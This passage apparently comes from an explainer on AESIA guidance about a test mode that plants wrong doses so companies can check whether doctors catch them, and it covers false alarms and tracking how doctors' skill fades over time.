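AESIA says that companies should use this mode only in test environments, because a planted error could hurt a real patient. Doctors who know they are in a test may look harder than usual, much as pilots expect trouble in a simulator. A company would also have to include correct doses to measure false alarms. If it repeated the test with new cases over several years, it could begin to estimate how fast its doctors' skill was fading, and so how much practice they needed.
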